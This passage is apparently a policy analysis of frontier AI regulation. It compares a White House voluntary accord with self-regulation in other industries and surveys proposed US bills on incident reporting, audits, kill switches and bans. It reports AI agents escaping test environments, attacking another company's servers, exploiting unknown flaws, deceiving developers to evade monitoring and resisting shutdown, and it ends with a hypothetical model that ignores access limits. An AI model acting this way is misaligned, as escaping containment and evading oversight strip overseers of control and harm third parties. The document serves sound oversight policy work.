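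The accord's biggest weakness is that it doesn't specify who may audit or what an audit must cover. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could both meet the commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, or keep the largest risks out of the audit's scope, and still receive a favourable report. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on audit quality.

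Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would probably gain from such requirements, but people without that interest describe the same gap. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and Mondaq also cites the lack of technical standards. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement with a troubled history in other industries.

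The signatories plan to fill some of these gaps by meeting regularly to agree on standards, but agreeing with rivals to slow down could expose them to lawsuits. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits against developers over their alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The accord, meanwhile, sets no penalty for a company that fails its audit. Failing might not even do much damage to the company's reputation, because the auditors report to its own board and none of the four layers requires it to publish what they find.

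## What have voluntary codes and compulsory rules achieved in other industries?

In the 1990s, the American chemical industry had a voluntary safety code with no penalties and no outside auditors. There is better evidence about this code than about most voluntary schemes, because federal law required the companies' plants to report the toxic chemicals they released. Researchers could use those reports to check whether companies that adopted the code behaved any better than the rest.

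### The chemical industry's code

The chemical industry created its code, Responsible Care, in response to falling public trust. In 1984 an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 58% of the American public had an unfavourable view of the industry, up from 40% in 1980, and most people did not distinguish between companies. The industry's main trade association launched the code in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it.

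*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a code of more than 100 management practices, ranging from waste to emergency planning. Members set their own targets and graded their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the method as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

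King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those of similar-sized plants in the same business. Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to join. In the simplest comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between firms or plants, so the evidence that the code failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Toxic releases across the industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report steady progress while doing no better than non-members.

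Companies that join a code may also differ from the rest in ways the data don't capture. If the joiners had the hardest pollution to remove, for example, the code would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this partly by using data on a company's other plants. Suppose local pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuades Dow Chemical to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then comes under the code for a reason unrelated to its own pollution, which makes the comparison with outside plants fairer. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when plants were cutting it by about 4% a year.

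This method would give misleading results if cleaner technology spread from one of a company's plants to the others. The estimate also changed between versions of the study. In an earlier one with 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and an increase of 7–9% in only some calculations. None of these results suggests that the code reduced pollution, but it is much less certain that the code increased it.

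King and Lenox suggest how a code could make things worse. After an accident, a member can point to the code as proof that it followed accepted practice. Critics also find it harder to tell careless companies from careful ones when all belong to the same scheme. Members under less pressure may then make less effort.

Membership does, however, seem to have reduced accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years. According to their presentation of the research, they counted only accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66, though even that reduction would save $180 million a year.

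The larger estimate assumes that official pressure over pollution pushed firms to join the code but did not otherwise affect accidents, when such pressure may well have made firms more careful in general. Still, members had fewer accidents by both methods, and a chemical plant explosion is more like an AI catastrophe than steady pollution is.

One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and makes the news, while extra pollution does the company little harm and few people notice it. If so, a voluntary code works best against harms that companies already have reasons to avoid. An AI developer suffers some embarrassment if its agents attack another company's servers, but almost none if it quietly loosens a safety threshold.

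The industry later tightened the code. In 2002 it answered critics by pointing to a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* explains that from 2005 every member needed certification from an independent body. The White House accord requires an external auditor, so it resembles this later version more than the one that failed to reduce pollution.

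### Codes with a regulator behind them

American nuclear operators set up a stronger scheme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His title refers to the danger that another serious accident at any plant would turn the public against all the operators.

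INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other operators, and a poor rating can raise an operator's insurance premiums. The chemical companies graded themselves, and one that neglected its code risked an uncomfortable meeting with other chief executives. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, add three further differences from Responsible Care: INPO had fewer members, government regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could punish an operator that ignored the institute. INPO has twice passed its findings to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

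The evidence for INPO is weaker than the evidence on chemicals because researchers have no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join such a scheme at the same time. The NRC was also regulating the same plants throughout. INPO may therefore deserve most of the credit for safer reactors or only a little of it.

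In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied many American industrial facilities that had promised to police themselves. Facilities under close regulatory surveillance were more likely to follow through, and those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to. Regulators don't choose at random whom to watch, so the closely watched facilities may have differed in other ways. But the result fits the contrast between INPO and Responsible Care. It also suggests that self-policing has the least effect at the companies that most need to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

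Self-regulation can fail even when a government regulator oversees it. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft makers' employees do part of the work of certifying new aircraft, and Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. The agency did not fully understand new flight software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

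This one failure shows how a regulator with strong legal powers can fail because it depends on the company for its knowledge. It does not prove that delegation generally makes flying more dangerous, since commercial flying is very safe overall. INPO reduced the problem of depending on the company for knowledge by using inspectors who knew reactors well but worked for other operators. A government that wanted to inspect OpenAI would also need people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for OpenAI or its competitors.

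### Compulsory inspections

Some of the best evidence on compulsory rules comes from workplace safety, because regulators have sometimes chosen at random which workplaces to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that the inspectors had not chosen. Inspections reduced the injury rate by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

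The researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw, so they built a comparison group from firms in the same industry and region. This meant the study was not quite a randomised experiment, and the U.S. Department of Labor, which reviewed it, rated the causal evidence as moderate for this reason. The Department also noted that injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

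A later federal programme chose workplaces for inspection truly at random. Between 2001 and 2010 it covered 13,251 workplaces, mostly factories, warehouses, transport firms and nursing homes, with injury rates two to four times the national average. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the trial's funder, reports that serious injuries fell by 3% at the workplaces chosen for inspection. This was the result the researchers had committed to reporting before they analysed the data, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

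The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), is more favourable. It estimates that each inspection led to 2.4 (9%) fewer serious injuries over five years. The first figure may be too low, partly because inspectors visited, within the next three years, 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. Inspections probably prevent between 3% and 9% of serious injuries at dangerous workplaces.

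An inspection cost the government about $3,400. That is roughly $1,400 per serious injury prevented if the published estimate is right, or $4,250 using the original analysis's estimate of 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection. Neither figure includes what employers spent to comply.

Johnson and colleagues calculate that the same number of inspections could have prevented up to twice as many injuries if the regulator had chosen the workplaces better. This matters for policy because the value of more enforcement is disputed. *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health*, published by the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that no evidence shows significant gains from more inspections or higher average fines. The trials don't contradict this, because they measured the effect of inspecting workplaces already on the regulator's list of dangerous ones.

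### Laws that require disclosure

Governments can also require companies to report failures and leave it to others to react. By the end of 2009, 45 American states had laws requiring companies to tell people when a breach exposed their personal data. People who know that a thief has their details can freeze their credit, and companies that fear the publicity may improve their security.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compares identity theft complaints from 2002 to 2009 across states, which adopted disclosure laws at different times. After allowing for differences in income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud, it finds that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%.

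This estimate is fragile. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, describes an early version of the study, with data up to 2007, that found a reduction of only 2%. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes the researchers' conclusion at the time that the effect was not statistically significant. The complaints come from victims, many of whom don't know how the thief got their details, so the researchers had to infer how much of the identity theft came from breaches. They could not just count breaches before and after each law because, as Romanosky and colleagues explain in a later draft, the laws compel companies to report breaches, so the number on record rises even if security improves.

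The effect of data breach notification laws seems to depend heavily on what they require. Kesari (2022), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared states that had a given rule with a blend of similar states that lacked it. Requiring companies to tell consumers about a breach had little effect, as did giving consumers a right to sue. But where companies also had to notify a state regulator, reports of identity theft fell by about 10%. Laws that covered low-risk breaches too seemed to increase identity theft by 4%, perhaps because people ignore warnings when they get too many.

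Disclosure may have little effect on consumers' behaviour. In 2014 Home Depot, America's largest home improvement chain, disclosed that thieves had taken 56 million card numbers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, used one bank's debit card records to study 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. Customers could switch more easily at the 188 stores with a Lowe's, the main rival chain, within three miles than at the other 114. Hydari and colleagues found no sign that sales fell more at the stores near a Lowe's.

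The sales figures varied too much to rule out a relative fall of about 15%. The figures for customer visits were more precise and make a fall of much more than 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss any loss that affected all the stores equally. Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that customers will punish an AI developer for a security failure. Together with Kesari's result, it suggests that incident reports do more good when they go to an authority that can act on them.

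### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their approval every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Some audits sold for only $200–$300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so auditors presumably made up some of the readings, even though they could lose the right to work as auditors for filing inaccurate reports.

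Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits and left half of them, chosen at random, under the old system. For the other half they made four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
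- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings proved accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits wrongly reported that a plant was within the legal limit. The changes cut this false reporting by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives rather than from choosing better auditors.

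The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Truthful audits might have achieved much less if nobody had been able to punish the plants.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. But the conflict of interest also arises outside Gujarat. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

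Reformers have found this conflict hard to remove. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress left this out of its 2002 accounting reform. Duflo and colleagues knew of no country that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

The lesson from Gujarat probably applies to AI better than most, because it concerns auditors' incentives rather than pollution. The signatories of the White House accord choose their own auditors, as the plants did. They could instead pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the auditors. A second team could also repeat some of the tests without warning. The measurement is harder to copy. An engineer can take another sample from the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but no such limit exists for a model's tendency to disobey instructions.

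### How well frontier AI fits the conditions for success

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), Andrew King names three features of effective voluntary schemes. Either a campaign group or a government that threatens regulation can put pressure on members from outside the industry. Members face clear and impartial checks, and they have a forum for agreeing on new rules as circumstances change. The nuclear case adds a small membership, weak competition between members and a shared fate.

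| Condition | Where it held | Frontier AI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Nuclear operators | Mostly met among American developers |
| Weak competition | Nuclear operators | Not met |
| A failure at one company harms the rest | Nuclear operators, and chemical companies after Bhopal | Partly met |
| Impartial checks by people who understand the technology | INPO inspections, Gujarat after the reform | Promised, but companies choose their auditors |
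| Outside penalties for failure | Nuclear operators, Gujarat | None in the White House accord |
| A forum for new rules | Responsible Care, INPO | Planned under the accord |

Competition may be the most serious obstacle. A nuclear operator could tell others about a faulty valve without losing customers to them, but an AI developer that explains how its agents escaped may help rivals by revealing its training methods. Developers may also gain customers when a rival has an accident. In AI, these incentives work against the cooperation that a shared reputation encourages.

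A threat to an industry's reputation can also lead it to improve its image instead of its conduct. King and Lenox point out that a trade association facing such a threat can help its members this way. According to Nash, who studied environmental codes, trade associations have imposed them only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The White House accord came after months of bad publicity, and without published audits outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it improves conduct or image.

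Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, warns that bad performers may join a voluntary scheme for cover, that members may neglect their duties, and that companies outside the scheme may benefit without contributing. The largest American developers have signed the accord, so it did not attract only companies that needed cover, but no foreign developer has signed. The signatories might also be unable to punish a member that neglected its duties, because antitrust rules often restrict the penalties that competitors may impose on one another. Such restrictions were part of the chemical association's difficulty.

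The accord is therefore closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. It improves on the chemical industry's self-grading by using outside auditors, but it has nothing like the NRC's power to shut a plant. The threat of regulation, which King considers important, is weak while the president and the Speaker of the House resist new rules.

The differences between AI and these other industries matter as much as the conditions. Workplace injuries happen every year and mostly have familiar causes. An inspector knows what an unguarded machine looks like and can see whether the owner has fixed it. Routine inspections would probably also help with similar parts of developer security, such as whether monitors are switched on or how many people can copy the weights. They would be less useful against a new kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to test for. Rules can also become outdated much faster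 in AI than in factories.

Even the successful measures had modest effects. Inspections that reduce injuries by 9% are well worth $3,400 each because every injury prevented is a clear gain. If inspections reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by the same proportion, more than 90% of the risk would remain. The reduction would still be worth having because the potential harm is so large, but it would not make frontier AI safe. The estimates don't show what stronger powers would achieve, such as the NRC's power to stop a reactor, because researchers have not been able to test those in the same way.

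Success would also be very hard to measure. Suppose a law halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would rise from about 82% to 90%, so such a decade would be very weak evidence that the law had worked. King and Lenox, who had ten years of compulsory reports from thousands of plants, thought that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

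Researchers could instead count less serious failures, such as agents that escape a test environment or enter a system without permission. These are already common enough to study, but nobody has a complete record of them. Requiring developers to report them would start one. As with data breaches, the number of reported failures would probably rise at first, even if developers were becoming more careful. Researchers would therefore need an independent measure, such as surprise tests of every developer's containment, to tell whether reporting had improved or security had worsened.

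## What kinds of new rules are proposed?

Members of Congress have proposed rules for frontier AI that range from publishing a safety plan to a ban on the most powerful models. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. From the lightest to the most intrusive, the main kinds are:

| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | Who checks | Routes to catastrophe it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
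| Published safety plan | Write down how it manages severe risks, publish the plan and follow it | Regulators and the public | All three, as far as the plan covers them |
| Incident reporting | Tell an authority about a serious failure within days | A government office | Theft and loss of control |
| Third-party audit | Let an outside firm check that it follows its plan | An auditor the developer hires | All three, as far as the plan covers them |
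| Compulsory security standard | Put particular protections in place | Inspectors or auditors | Theft and loss of control |
| Licensed private verifier | Let a licensed body judge whether its safeguards are good enough | The verifier, under government supervision | All three |
| Pre-deployment approval | Wait for clearance before releasing a model | A public authority or licensed body | Misuse |
| Emergency power | Stop or restrict a model when ordered to | A cabinet secretary | All three, once officials see the danger |
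| Ban | Not build or release certain models at all | A federal agency and prosecutors | Loss of control |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, contains five of these: plans, incident reports, audits, licensed verifiers and emergency powers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It began as part of a 269-page draft, which they split into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

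The bill's duties increase with a company's size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) must publish a report on each new model it releases and tell the government about serious incidents. A company also needs a safety plan and a yearly audit if, over the past three years, it had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company with revenues above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion needs a licensed verifier as well.

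The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That may become a problem, because training methods keep getting more efficient. A company that built an equally dangerous model with half as much computing power could have no duties under the bill.

### Safety plans and incident reports

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that departed from its own published plan would break federal law. The plan would have to explain how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects the weights and responds to incidents. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Federal or state attorneys general could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a new violation, so fines for a year-long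 breach could reach $365 million.

A plan like this can fail because the developer writes it, and today's voluntary frameworks are often so vague that a company could hardly break them. To prevent this, the bill would have a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, set minimum requirements within 180 days of the law's passage. The plans' effectiveness would depend heavily on those requirements, which nobody has written yet.

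Developers could also still weaken their plans. They would have to publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change, which would help prevent quiet revisions like those Zhu found. But unless the minimum requirements included a duty to pause, the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge.

The incident reporting rules depend less on a company's own promises. A developer would have 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary about any of four events: someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, the developer loses control of a model, or a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If people were in immediate danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. Reports would be confidential, and members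 of the public could also submit them. Large developers would also send a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

Kesari found that breach notification works better when a regulator receives the notice, which is a reason to favor this design. Its weak point is that the reporting period starts only once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI might have argued that the warning its staff saw in May was not reportable, particularly because the bill does not define loss of control. A rule that covered near misses, such as any escape from a test environment, would make that argument harder.

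Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has proposed something closer to this. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), her framework would make developers promptly report dangerous hacking abilities, failures of critical safeguards, unsafe self-improvement and loss of control over agents. Representative Deborah Ross has a lighter bill that would make it easier to report AI flaws voluntarily. Officials would learn much more under Cantwell's approach, but they would need enough staff to tell the alarming reports from the routine ones.

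### Audits and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act provides for two kinds of outside review. An auditor checks whether a developer followed its plan, while a licensed verifier judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. A developer that followed an inadequate plan could therefore still pass its audit.

The audit rules fill several gaps in the White House accord. Auditors must have technical expertise and may have no financial interest in the developer. Developers must give them access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, and may not make payment depend on the result. They must also publish the report with sensitive passages removed. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, as in Gujarat, where this arrangement led to many false reports.

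Verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, would need a licence from the Under Secretary. A verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer could not suppress a bad one. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the planned response is adequate. If the verifier decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

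Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, argues that AI moves too fast for Congress to write a single testing method into law. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. This is a sensible way to avoid outdated rules. However, catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier could keep its licence for many years before it was exposed. Developers would also choose their own verifiers and might prefer less demanding ones.

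The bill gives the government one useful defence against this, which is that the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings. If these assessments were frequent and unannounced, verifiers would have a reason to be honest, much as Gujarat's auditors did once engineers began to repeat some of their readings.

It's harder to see how a verifier would apply the bill's standard. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, verifiers would judge safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would save 5,000 lives through medical research but might help someone kill a million people. The model passes if the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, which means 1,000 expected deaths, but fails if it is 1 in 100, which means 10,000. Nobody can measure such a probability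 well enough to tell the two cases apart, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

A developer might also ignore the verifier's advice. The bill sets fines for refusing access or failing to respond, but no express fine for rejecting a recommended repair. Commerce might use its regulations to require repairs. Fathom, which otherwise supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

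Compulsory verification would also be slow to start. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after it licensed the first available verifier to hire one. Even if Commerce issued that licence the day it finished the rules, developers might not have to hire a verifier until about 18 months after the law passed. If the law were signed in March 2027, the first compulsory assessments would take place in late 2028 or later. By then, if Anthropic's forecast is right, AI could have been doing the work of top research teams for more than a year.

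OpenAI's proposals have the same timing problem. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which OpenAI published in June, recommends that Congress build on what the state laws in California, New York and Illinois have in common. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists duties that have to be carried out in sequence, but leaves out the earlier steps. For instance, an auditor can't compare two developers' test results until someone has settled which tests both should run.

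### Compulsory security standards

A security standard specifies the protections a company must have, whereas a safety plan lets the company choose them. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer's plan to cover how the developer protects unpublished weights from theft or tampering, but the bill sets no level of protection. Commerce could set one in its minimum requirements, perhaps drawing on RAND's security levels.

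The bill also does not specifically require developers to contain their own agents, although its duties on internal use and incident response relate to containment. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's original sponsors, called for containment language after the Hugging Face attack.

Containment is better suited to a fixed standard than most parts of AI safety. A rule could require developers to monitor every test in which an agent uses tools, and to confirm beforehand that the test environment has no unintended internet connection. An inspector could check both without judging how dangerous the model is. The monitoring requirement would have addressed a failure at OpenAI in July, and the connection check would have addressed the failure behind Anthropic's three incidents. Such a rule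 could fail if developers treated it as a checklist, since OpenAI's agents also exploited flaws that the company did not know it had.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write and maintain standards for how organisations can use AI agents securely. According to Crowell & Moring, the standards would include several layers of protection, so that one failure does not leave an agent out of control.

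This bill connects the calls for security spending with the calls for rules, because it concerns the banks, hospitals and offices that run agents as well as the companies that build them. However, companies have to follow a standard only if a law, regulator or contract requires it, and Crowell & Moring mention no penalty. If Congress made the standard compulsory, a large bank could probably comply at modest cost, but a small water utility would need money and staff. Without funding, the utility might avoid AI tools, including those that would help it find its own weaknesses.

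### Approval before release

None of the rules so far would make a developer wait for permission to release a model. The FRONTIER Act requires a report on a new model's risks before or at release, so officials might not see the report until customers have the model. The bill also requires large developers to register with Commerce by filing ownership and contact details and paying a fee, but they don't have to pass a test.

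A bill being negotiated in the Senate would go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on the bill. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should test the models.

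A power to block releases is weaker than a requirement for approval, because the developer can release a model whenever officials are slow, short of staff or unwilling to act. Under an approval requirement, the developer would have to wait until officials approved the model. The difference would be small in practice if the Senate bill made developers submit each model a fixed time before release, but otherwise large.

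Two other proposals would involve the government before models are released. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would create a NIST-led process to test and verify models. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a Human Control Over AI Act with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems, which implies that someone would have to authorise each system.

Approval is best suited to preventing misuse, since criminals mostly get access to private models through public releases. It does much less to prevent theft or loss of control, because a developer has a finished model on its servers for weeks or months before asking to release it. An approval rule that covered only public release would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

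Approval also requires a government office that can test frontier models well. The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI for the Commerce Department. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress had not formally authorised the center at the time. An office without enough experts might approve whatever a developer's own tests supported, or hold up harmless models for months.

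### Emergency powers

Two bills introduced on the same day, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would let a cabinet secretary halt a model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
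| When | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | After an incident such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Technical duty | None specific to shutdown | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down the model |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

A bipartisan House bill from Reps. Lieu and Moran would require AI companies to maintain a kill switch for frontier AI. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes this duty and who may order the switch's use. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* covers the triggers, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covers the fines. A company that failed to maintain the switch could be fined up to $2 million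 a day, even if nothing went wrong.

The Kill Switch Act mostly limits damage that has already begun, while the FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent damage. An order under the FRONTIER Act could cover a model's training and internal use as well as its release. The Secretary could issue a first order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem, or immediately if the danger was too urgent. This order would last up to 45 days. A longer order would need a written finding with reasons and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. People who deliberately defied an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

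How early the Secretary could act is open to dispute. Fathom interprets the bill as allowing the Secretary to use this power only when a catastrophe is close. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this means the risk has to exist now, but the disaster might still be a year away. A Secretary who wanted to act early could rely on that wording, and a court would eventually have to decide whether it justified the action.

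The Kill Switch Act may not cover a model that escapes during testing. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The article describes shutdown orders as a response to harm by a deployed model, but a model still in testing has no customers or revenue. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents count, and it would need to include unreleased models for the law to cover a case like July's.

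The two bills would also clash if Congress passed both as written. Under the FRONTIER Act, any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own emergency orders, unless another law expressly refers to that section of the Act. Its drafters may have wanted to stop officials from using safety as a pretext to act against a company they disliked. But the clause could also prevent the Department of Homeland Security from enforcing some shutdown orders.

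Neither power would work once copies of the weights were outside the developer's control. An order can make OpenAI shut down its own servers, but it can't delete a file from a thief's computer or recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Both powers also depend on a Secretary who is told in time and is willing to use them, which is another reason to want prompt incident reports. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would have the advantage of taking effect as soon as the bill became law, long before the first verifier started work.

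### Bans

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until the government set up an agency to protect the public from AI risks. Crowell & Moring report that the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down.

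The bill's effect depends on whether a model must meet one of these criteria or all of them. If one were enough, the bill would ban models that companies use today, because current models already help to build their successors and have broken into real systems. If all were required, a developer could stay within the law with a model that was extremely good at hacking but shut down when told to. An official would also have to test for these abilities, and a model that had them might already be dangerous to test.

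Unlike any lighter rule, a ban would work even if nobody knows how to make such a model safe. Audits and approvals depend on a safe version existing and on somebody being able to recognise it. But a ban would not bind developers in other countries, so it would need the kind of international agreement that Amodei made the last step of his plan. It would also give up any good the banned models might have done.

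Proposals on recursive self-improvement range from disclosure requirements to a ban. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require developers to disclose it and admit auditors. Amodei's proposed waiting period would only delay it. Khanna's planned bill would prohibit models capable of it until federal safeguards were in place, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban it. Since AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, lawmakers writing a prohibition would have to define how much AI help is too much. The waiting period mostly avoids this problem because officials would only need to check dates and access records.

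Khanna would also make employees criminally liable for disabling technical safeguards. This might deter a manager who would treat a company fine as a business expense, but staff who fear prosecution may be slower to admit mistakes.

### One model under two sets of rules

Imagine that an American company trains a model called Heron. Heron is very good at breaking into industrial control systems, and it sometimes ignores limits on what it may access. The company wants to release it in June.

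Suppose first that the law requires only a published plan and incident reports. In March, the company tests Heron against the thresholds in its plan. If the tests reveal the danger and the plan clearly forbids release without stronger safeguards, the company must hold Heron back or break the law. The rules can stop the release only at this point, and whether they do depends on the company's own tests and the wording of its plan.

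In April, Heron escapes from a test environment and enters another company's server. The developer must report this within 72 hours. Officials learn of the danger two months before the release, but these rules give them no power to prevent it. They can ask questions, warn the companies that run power and water systems, or embarrass the developer. If the law also allowed emergency orders, the Commerce Secretary could stop Heron at this point.

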